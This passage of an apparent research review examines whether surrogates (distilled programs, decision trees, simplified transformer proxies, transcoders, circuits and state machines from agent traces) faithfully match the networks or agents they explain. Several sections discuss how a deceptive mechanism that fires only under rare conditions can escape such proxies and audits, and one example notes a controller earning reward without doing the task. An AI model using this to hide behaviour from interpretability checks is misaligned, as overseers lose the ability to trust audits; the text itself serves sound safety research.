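| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:17 | Crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed after 3,232 m |

The programs finished on every track and the networks finished on none. This is strong evidence that the programs drive better, but it counts against them as explanations of the networks. Someone who read a program to predict how its network would handle E-Road would have expected a safe lap, but a perfectly faithful surrogate would have crashed at the same corner as the network.

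Blocked sensors had a similar effect. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors had a 50% chance of returning no reading, the CG-Speedway-1 network crashed after 21 m and its program after 1,976 m. Because the program coped far better with the fault, it was a poor predictor of the fault's effect on the network.

Transfer and fidelity need separate scores. Lap times measure transfer, which is how well a policy performs in a new environment. To measure fidelity there, the evaluator can compare the program's actions with the network's on sensor readings recorded while either one drives, which doesn't require the network to finish a lap.

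Verma and colleagues do not report such a comparison for the new tracks, so it is unclear where the program and the network start to drive differently. The crash distances are consistent with two possibilities. The two policies might match closely until one sharp corner, in which case the program would still describe most of the network's driving, or they might differ from the start, as the steering figures suggest.

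### PROPEL and the distillation gap

On the Aalborg track, the program took 49 seconds longer per lap than the network it was distilled from. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of loss the distillation gap. The gap is the difference in return, J(π) − J(g), and does not measure fidelity.

One cause of the gap is that a network learns without any regard for what a program can express. Their method, PROPEL, deals with this by building the teacher on top of the program. Each round has two steps:

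1. Update: PROPEL keeps the current program g fixed and trains a network f to correct it. The combined policy is h(s) = g(s) + λ·f(s), where λ is a small number that keeps h close to g.
2. Project: PROPEL uses imitation, again in the style of DAgger, to find the program closest to h. This program starts the next round.

Suppose a cart-pole program applies a force of 2 times the pole's angle. After the update, the combined policy applies 0.26 at an angle of 0.1 and 0.48 at an angle of 0.2. If programs can only multiply the angle by a constant, the best fit by least squares is

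(0.1 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.48) / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 2.44

The new program applies 2.44 times the angle. This keeps all of the improvement except the small part that no constant can express. The next correction starts from 2.44.

The paper proves that these losses do not build up from round to round. After T rounds, the average extra cost compared with the best possible program is of order

σ·√(1/T + ε) + β

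where ε bounds the error in each projection, and σ and β measure the noise and bias in estimating which way to improve. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy. Because it compares PROPEL with the best program in the language, it says nothing about how far that program is from the best network, or from any particular network.

PROPEL narrowed the gap considerably on two small control problems.

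| Policy | MountainCar (continuous) | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 97 | −133 |
| NDPS program | 67 | −436 |
| PROPEL program | 96 | −188 |
| VIPER tree | 65 | −394 |
| PROPEL tree | 97 | −139 |

In TORCS, Verma and colleagues trained each method 25 times per track. On the hardest track, Alpine 2, the networks crashed in 92% of runs, as did the NDPS programs and VIPER trees that imitated networks, while PROPEL's programs crashed in 16%. The networks, NDPS programs and VIPER trees had identical crash rates on all five tracks, which suggests that the NDPS programs and VIPER trees failed whenever the networks they imitated did.

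Much of that improvement came from the starting point. PROPEL began with a simple hand-written controller that never crashed but took almost seven minutes to lap Alpine 2. When PROPEL began with a trained network instead, its programs crashed in 92% of runs, just like the networks.

PROPEL's programs also transferred better to new tracks. Five tracks give 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. The programs finished at least half of their runs in 10 of these pairings, compared with five for PROPEL's trees and two for ordinary networks. Those networks were trained separately, so this comparison does not measure fidelity. A PROPEL program imitates the combined policy from the last round, which exists only to produce the program. PROPEL can therefore make a good readable policy, but it cannot explain an existing network.

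### How much of the transfer gap came from the training

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred because they drove slowly rather than because they were programs. The lap times make this plausible. On Aalborg, which is 2,588 m long, they imply that the network averaged about 24 metres per second and the program about 16.

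They retrained the networks with a more cautious reward. At each step the reward is

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, this simplifies to V·(β − |d|). The original networks had β = 1, so going faster still earned more reward at a distance of 0.7 from the centre. With β = 0.5, going faster at that distance loses reward.

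Thirteen of 30 cautious networks trained on the first track learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76% also finished on CG Track 2 and 69% on E-Road, where all the original networks had crashed. On Aalborg, only four of 15 learned to complete the track, but all four finished on both new tracks. They were also faster than the program on both, lapping Ruudskogen in 2:46 compared with the program's 3:20.

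This shows that a network can transfer in TORCS, but speed probably doesn't fully explain why the networks transfer less well than the programs. The cautious networks averaged 1:17 per lap on the first track, slower than the program's 1:02, yet about a quarter of them crashed on one new track and almost a third on the other. All three NDPS programs finished on both. Rajabpour and colleagues did not run NDPS with the cautious reward, so the comparison changes the reward only for the networks.

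The gap shrank most in Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around and handles markers. Earlier work trained policies on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids. The programs, from a system called LEAPS, could check only the robot's immediate surroundings, while the networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The table shows average returns on the large grids, out of a maximum of 1.

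| Task | Program | Original network | Network with the limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The programs lost their lead on the first two tasks and fell far behind on the next two. The limited view helps because a robot that sees only the nearest cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. But the limited view was not enough by itself. A more complex network with built-in memory had the same view and scored at most 0.37 on the large grids.

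The third benchmark was a parking task in which a car has to leave a space between two others. The programs were small finite-state machines that switch between actions such as "forward and left" and "back and right". When the space was tighter than in training, the networks did slightly better on average, succeeding in 18% of attempts compared with 16% for the machines. But two of the 30 machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

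Rajabpour and colleagues propose benchmarks that require data structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as stacks and queues. In one example, SparseMaze, the corridors are two cells wide, so following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. A network with memory scored 0.09 on 20-by-20 mazes, the size it was trained on, and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. A language model, prompted repeatedly to improve a Python program, produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes in order of length. This program scored 1.00 on both sizes.

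However, this comparison doesn't meet the paper's own standard. The winning program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, then plans a route before it moves, but the task as described lets the agent sense only the cells around it. A fair test would give both kinds of policy the same information, as the Karel experiment did.

The original TORCS networks crashed on new tracks at least partly because they had been rewarded for driving fast on tracks that allowed it and had never needed to learn to slow down for sharper turns. The program drove more slowly and succeeded on the new tracks, but this mismatch with its teacher did not reveal anything hidden in the network.

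### Replacing the network with a readable policy

If the program drives acceptably, one could deploy it instead of the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for this in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, which undermines trust in all of them.

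Rudin also gives a real-world counterpart to the two-feature example from Lakkaraju and colleagues: COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, and anyone can check what it uses.

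The most direct way to apply this idea to policies is to train a readable policy from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree with PPO, an algorithm normally used for neural networks. The tree always acts with ordinary yes-or-no splits, which SYMPOL treats as smooth only when calculating how to adjust the tree. People read the same tree that chooses the actions, so there is no separate surrogate whose fidelity needs to be checked.

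Marton and colleagues found a flaw in one of these trees by reading it, before any test exposed the problem. The tree was trained in DistShift, a grid world where an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top right corner. It solved the task every time, but its splits showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and policies that people could not read failed in the same way. A tree retrained with random positions checked for the goal and solved the varied task. If the tree had been distilled from a network, they would also have had to check the network, as the toy Pong tree showed.

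In some settings, a readable policy can be provably optimal. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) study two-dimensional worlds divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. They prove that a program made of subgoals ("from this edge, head for that one") can always reach the target in the fewest possible moves, and they bound the program's size. One action per region is not enough, because the shortest path may cross a region twice in different directions. The result applies only to fully known worlds without randomness.

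The main objection to replacement is that some networks outperform every readable policy found so far. The average returns from the SYMPOL study illustrate both sides.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Tree distilled from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

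On three of the five tasks, replacing the network lowers performance little or not at all. On LunarLander, the directly trained tree performs better than the distilled one but far worse than the network.

Rudin responds to this objection by arguing that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and readable models helped her team find and fix errors in the data. She allows that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but she had not encountered one. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, where a prediction does not change the next input. The LunarLander result suggests that control problems can be harder to solve with a small model.

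Readable policies can, however, handle a growing range of tasks. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a Python controller and revises it based on how it plays. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and won by 18. On Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, the controllers outscored a network trained for 20 million steps, but they lost to it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The language model for these games was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

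*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) found that, in 14 pursuit and navigation games, a systematic search through a small programming language produced better programs of this kind than a language-model coding agent did, and that combining the two worked best.

A readable policy is also easier to repair. Ahmed and colleagues wrote three controllers for the game Flappy Bird and then changed its physics in eight ways. All three worked without modification under four of the changes. Adjusting only the numbers in the code fixed some of the other failures, but reversed gravity required a different program.

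Their controllers need a list of objects as input, so they cannot work from raw pixels, and they are likely to be weaker on tasks that require planning far ahead. A program may also match a network's return without being as good at the task. Their controller for Hopper, the one-legged robot, earned a return of 1,155 but moved only 1.46 m in 1,000 steps, because the reward includes a bonus for staying upright. Before replacing a network with a program, one would have to check that the program does the task as well as earning the reward. If no program passes that check, the network stays in use, and understanding it still requires a surrogate that matches it in the conditions it will encounter.

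## Simplified transformers that match in training and diverge outside it

A simplified model can also keep most of the original network and replace one part with something easier to understand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models, which they call proxies, stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs. They used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

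### A bracket-matching task and three simplifications

The task is to predict the closing brackets in strings such as ( [ ] { } ). There are 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Friedman and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 strings and scored them on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners. They used three kinds of test string:

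- Seen structures: the pattern of opening and closing brackets appeared in training, but with different bracket types. For example, ( [ ] ) might become { }.
- Unseen structures: the pattern is new, but the nesting is no deeper than in training.
- Greater depth: the nesting goes beyond 10 levels.

Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer. An attention head determines how much each position draws on the others. It computes a query q for the current position and a key k for each position it can read, all of them lists of 32 numbers. The weight on position j is

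weight(j) = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the positions i that the head can read. The trained networks resembled an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the unmatched bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

1. Projection: they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found the directions in which these vary most, using singular value decomposition. The proxy keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
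2. Clustering: they sorted the keys and queries into groups, and the proxy replaces each one with the centre of the nearest group.
3. Single-item attention: the proxy puts all the weight on the position that had the highest weight. This method does not depend on a sample of data.

The original networks were almost perfect on seen and unseen structures and scored about 75% at greater depth. The projected proxy, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of seen structures but diverged considerably on unseen ones. Clustering produced a similar gap, so both methods made the network look worse at generalising than it was. The proxy with single-item attention matched the original everywhere except at greater depth, where it did slightly better, much as some distilled programs outperform their teachers.

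Almost every new string from the training distribution has an unseen structure, because there are so many possible patterns. Friedman and colleagues tested a fresh sample of such strings, and the results were nearly identical to those on long unseen structures. The seen structures were all short, with at most 30 symbols. The four-dimensional proxy therefore failed on ordinary new strings from the distribution it was fitted to, which suggests underfitting. Greater depth is a better test for a coverage gap, because the sample contained no strings that deep.

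### What the simplified heads lost

Discarding a direction that varies little across the sample can change which bracket the head selects when the scores are close. Suppose the query is (1, 0.3), the key of the correct bracket is (1.9, 1) and the key of a wrong one is (2, 0). Their scores are 2.2 and 2.0, so the correct bracket gets more weight. Without the second direction, the scores are 1.9 and 2.0, so the wrong bracket does.

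Friedman and colleagues found that one of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones. On unseen structures, the proxies usually attended to a position an even number of places too early. The proxies kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer information about depth.

A proxy with eight dimensions did poorly on brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, where the original model often succeeded. At shallower depths, the two made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The proxy could therefore explain some of the original's errors at familiar depths, but not its behaviour beyond them. The original may use extra directions for deep brackets, and a decomposition fitted to shallower strings would drop those directions. More varied data might fix this, but Friedman and colleagues note that a feature can matter for generalisation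 and still account for too little variation to survive the simplification.

Single-item attention has the opposite effect. At greater depths, the original sometimes gives the correct bracket the highest weight but spreads too much weight over others. Suppose it puts 0.4 on the correct square bracket and 0.3 on each of two curly brackets. If the later computation follows the total weight for each type, it predicts a curly bracket. The proxy corrects this mistake by moving all the weight to the top item, so someone who studied only the proxy would miss the original's weakness.

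### Code completion in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. Each network had four layers of four attention heads. The researchers trained them on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on the characters that the original predicted correctly.

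Agreement between the simplified and original transformers was consistently higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages. It was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. The gaps in agreement were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby text.

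One head had an unusually large effect on names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement on these names at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in unfamiliar languages. The head appears to be an induction head, which helps copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. The 25% disagreement in Java is already a sign of underfitting, and changing the language increases disagreement by up to 14 percentage points.

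In another test, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Projection and clustering stayed just as faithful when a verb appeared in new combinations, but became slightly less faithful when sequences were longer than in training. Earlier research had found that networks that generalise well represent the new verb much like the familiar ones, which would explain why a simplification fitted to the familiar verbs still works.

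### What carries over to surrogates of policies

Nobody trained these networks to deceive, so the gaps show how much divergence ordinary simplification can produce. If a decision tree matches its teacher almost perfectly on familiar states and then diverges on new ones, that divergence alone is not evidence that the teacher is deceptive.

The size of the gaps is harder to generalize to policy surrogates. Friedman and colleagues' proxies change part of a network's internals and keep the rest of its weights, whereas a tree or program shares no weights with its teacher and only imitates its outputs, which might make a tree diverge more. But projection keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not they affect the prediction, while DAgger fits a tree directly to the teacher's actions, which could make the tree more faithful. The test strings were also fixed in advance, so a proxy's mistakes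 did not change its later inputs, whereas a policy surrogate's mistakes do. The networks were small, and the proxies simplified only one head at a time.

Imitating outputs on the training data can also leave behavior on other inputs undetermined. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed both conditions. A network could therefore succeed in training by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on strings such as ") (", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

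All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the ambiguous strings, some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few looked only at the first symbol. That last group can't have used the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because that rule gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Their use of it was therefore concealed on familiar strings, though nothing suggests this was intentional. A surrogate fitted only to the networks' answers on familiar strings could not tell them apart, however expressive it was.

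The networks' internals were more informative. On familiar strings, some attention heads responded to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the ambiguous strings. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing that rule. An internal pattern can therefore predict a network's behavior without causing it.

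### Replacement models built from sparse features

In larger language models, researchers often replace the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. One replacement, called a transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name the concept that activates a feature, which is much harder with the original neurons.

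*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to every later layer as well as their own. The largest version had 10 million features and gave the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, measured on the study's own prompts. These figures do not show which replacement is better, because *Circuit Tracing* kept only cases that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest ones.

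Errors can grow from layer to layer in a replacement model, much as they grow from step to step in a policy trained by behaviour cloning. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoders on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model, later transcoders receive inputs that earlier ones have already distorted.

To study a single prompt, the researchers added back the exact error that the transcoders made on it and held the attention weights fixed. By construction, the corrected model matches the original's output exactly. To test whether the two models work alike, the researchers perturbed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

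The method did particularly badly on a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, which the original model refused. The analysis of the disguised words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what led to the refusal. They suggest that the prompt was too far from the transcoders' normal inputs.

### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

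Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows in an informal note how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original lacks. The original takes the absolute value of each input separately:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learns this rule. But when Olah made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature for the whole of p. It did so because training favors sparsity, and one active feature is sparser than three.

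Suppose this feature has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input p, it gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 1), like the original. If the first input drops to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

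*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares Jacobians in real language models. Across 13 public transcoders, features that each closely matched a single neuron in the original MLP accounted for most of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. The other features matched the original Jacobian poorly.

The other features also varied more between training runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 features had a close match in a second run. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 did. The unmatched features may still correspond to recognisable concepts, but researchers have less reason to treat them as parts of the original model's computation.

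Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active original neurons, with a small trained correction. These models reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders but preserved the original model's next-token probabilities better. A lower average error did not guarantee closer behaviour, as with the tree that matched a pole-balancing network's forces but chattered.

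A replacement can also skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single-step rules that produce the same result. An auditor checking whether the model computes an intermediate answer could then reach the wrong conclusion.

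### Circuits and features on new inputs

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is meant to explain one behaviour. Researchers test it by disabling the rest of the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score the result as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 matches the full model.

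Circuits from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each found on one version of a task and tested on another. Out of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one transferred in 86 and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then answers a question about one of the boxes. A Qwen circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

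Finding a circuit on broader data can help it score well on more tasks. Llama's circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and its circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on a mixture of the two scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. However, this circuit consisted mostly of connections from the two separate circuits, so its high scores did not mean that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

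A circuit with a higher faithfulness score can also be the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. In one set of tests, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on held-out behaviour in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, the rate rose from 24% to 46% when the researchers disabled the components outside the circuit in a different way, which is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

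Individual features do not transfer reliably either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that these features transferred inconsistently between datasets. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting an MLP's output.

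*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives one possible reason for such failures. In a toy example, the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination even with full supervision, while sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features for each input, succeeded. The autoencoders' method of finding features was therefore at least part of the cause.

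### Looking for deception in a proxy

The proxy fidelity problem is the question of whether a proxy has learned the same mechanisms as the original network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings). Two networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so researchers who find no deceptive mechanism in a proxy can't conclude that the original has none.

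Friedman and colleagues' results suggest how a proxy could lose such a mechanism. If a behaviour appears only under a rare condition, the directions it uses may vary little in an ordinary sample, and projection discards the directions that vary least. Training a transcoder to minimise average error also penalises it little for omitting a computation that almost never affects its training data.

A suspicious mechanism in a proxy could also be an artefact of the simplification, like Olah's memorised feature, which existed in the transcoder but not in the original. As with the flaw in the toy Pong tree, only testing the original can show whether it has the mechanism.

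Barez and colleagues recommend that safety reports state how much of a model the analysis covered. If the analysis covered 30% of the computation, a deceptive mechanism could lie in the remaining 70%. An acceptable claim would be that researchers found no such mechanism among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate each connection's influence on the output.

They also suggest testing proxies with interchange interventions. Researchers run the original on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. They then make the corresponding swap in the proxy and check whether both outputs change in the same way. This is stricter than comparing outputs on unmodified inputs, because it checks whether the corresponding parts have the same effect. But it can reveal a mechanism that depends on a rare condition only if the test inputs include that condition.

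## Finite-state machines built from the traces of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software called a harness runs its tool calls, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The agent's policy maps a long text history to more text, so a decision tree over a few numerical features can rarely serve as a surrogate. But researchers usually have traces, which are logs of what the agent did in each run. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compress hundreds or thousands of traces into one small finite-state machine.

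A finite-state machine has a start state, other states, and labelled arrows between them. It reads a sequence one label at a time, each time following the arrow with that label from the current state. If the current state has no such arrow, the sequence does not fit the machine.

### From a log to a machine

The construction has four steps:

1. Reduce each message in a trace to an activity label, such as "search" or "edit". Researchers write the labelling rule separately for each dataset.
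2. Build a tree of the observed sequences, in which traces that begin the same way share a path.
3. Merge all the tree nodes that the same activity leads to, and add up how often each transition occurred.
4. Drop every transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

A trace with the five steps user, search, edit, search and execute gives a tree that is a chain of six nodes, counting the root. Merging the two search nodes leaves five states: start, user, search, edit and execute. The arrows run from start to user, user to search, search to edit, edit back to search, and search to execute. The merge creates a loop between search and edit, so the machine also accepts runs that go round the loop three times or skip editing.

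Suppose the log contains 100 traces like this one, plus one in which the agent executed code straight after an edit. Step 4 removes the arrow from edit to execute because it has a count of one and edit has another outgoing arrow. This makes the machine simpler, but an auditor looking for concealed behaviour might care most about a transition that occurred only once.

Each state records only the latest activity, so the machine can't express a rule such as "submit only if the tests have run at some point". The labels also discard content, so an edit that fixes a bug and one that adds a security hole can both become "edit".

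### What replay fitness measures

Cho and colleagues measure the match between a machine and a trace by replay fitness:

fitness = k / T

where T is the number of steps in the trace and k is the number that the machine can follow. In the example above, the trace "user, search, edit, execute" has a fitness of 3/4, because the machine has no arrow for the last step.

The machines built for twelve public datasets, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service, have 7 to 43 states. Their average fitness on held-out traces is at least 0.997. Their small size follows from the construction, which always produces one more state than there are labels. The dataset for the largest machine has 42 labels.

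A machine can also achieve high fitness without distinguishing right sequences from wrong ones. A machine with one state and an arrow back to it for every activity has a fitness of 1.000 on any sequence of known labels, and one of the older algorithms in the comparison produced this machine. Cho and colleagues therefore tested whether their machines also reject wrong sequences. On the labelled datasets of real traces, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. They were less sensitive to missing steps, and the machine for a telecom customer-service dataset rejected only 61% of traces with one step deleted. Cutting off the end of a trace does not affect fitness, so a trace can score perfectly even if the agent stopped halfway.

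Fitness measures whether the machine allows a step, while action agreement measures whether a surrogate predicts it, and the two scores can differ widely. The last three columns of the table give the share of next activities in held-out traces that three methods predicted correctly. The first method always guesses the most common activity, the second uses the machine, and the third is an LSTM, a small neural network that takes up to 50 earlier activities as input.

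| Dataset | States | Fitness | Commonest activity | Machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 0.999 | 49.1% | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| Airline service | 18 | 1.000 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Retail service | 19 | 1.000 | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Telecom service | 43 | 1.000 | 33.0% | 61.8% | 81.2% |

The LSTM's lead of 8 to 19 points means that the next activity depends on more than the latest one. The state machine therefore underfits as a predictor of the agent, even though it replays nearly every held-out trace. Some of its correct predictions do not concern the agent's choices. In the retail data, for example, a request for order details always precedes the tool's reply, regardless of the agent.

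Cho and colleagues also use the machines to predict which runs will fail. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their classifier reached 0.94 on the telecom data and between 0.77 and 0.90 on the other seven datasets of real traces.

Replay fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, so failing runs follow the machine's transitions as well as successful ones do. The classifier works because it also uses information about each state, such as how often the run visits it, how long the messages are and how many errors occur. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier with these features scored 0.813, while the same kind of classifier scored 0.793 without the machine, using only statistics of the activity sequence. The machine is a convenient way to organise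 a log, but the 0.94 does not measure its fidelity.

### One machine for four models

Three of the datasets come from a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same tasks. A single machine built from all four models' traces replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues infer that the harness shapes the sequence of activities more than the model does.

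The perfect score is nearly automatic, because the machine contains every transition that occurred at least twice in the combined training traces. A harder test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay the other models' traces on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the phone company. The models therefore share most of their transitions, often because they have no alternative. In the airline task, for example, once the agent has sent the customer a message, the customer has to reply before the agent can call a tool.

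The experiment changed the model and kept the harness fixed, so it can show that changing the model makes little difference to which transitions occur, but not how much difference a new harness would make. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same model behaved quite differently across harnesses. This supports the inference about the harness, but it does not mean the model is unimportant.

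Suppose two airline agents sometimes cancel a booking immediately after looking it up, one 1% of the time and the other 40% of the time. Their machines have the same transitions, and both have a replay fitness of 1.000. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fitness and still not distinguish between two agents whose behavior differs in a way that matters a great deal to the customer.

The transition counts would show this difference, and there is evidence that real models differ in such ways. When Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one model and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when they tested on the same model.

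In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified models from their actions alone. They had 14 models use the same browser harness to answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script recorded each agent's clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing, and a classifier used these records to predict which model was acting. They scored the classifier by F1, which is high only if it finds most of a model's runs and rarely attributes other models' runs to it. The average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Timing was the most informative signal. When the researchers added random delays and retrained the classifier, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents clicked and typed.

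Wang and colleagues also identified models from their behaviour, testing 24 models in three coding harnesses. They designed pairs of tasks that differ in one detail to see whether an agent checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the tests contradict the specification. They identified the correct model 91% to 99% of the time, using separate reference data for each harness. A safety auditor would want to know about these decisions, but a finite-state machine that records only which activity can follow which may leave them out.

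### When the tools or tasks change

To test their machines on unfamiliar traces, Cho and colleagues first replayed traces from one dataset through a machine built from another, and fitness fell to between 0.00 and 0.51. Different labels could cause much of this drop, since an airline machine has no arrow for a coding command. They then replaced 10% of the activities in a trace with others from the same dataset, which lowered fitness on SWE-agent from 0.999 to 0.818. This confirms that the machine is sensitive to order. However, no agent produced the altered traces, and neither test reran an agent with different tools.

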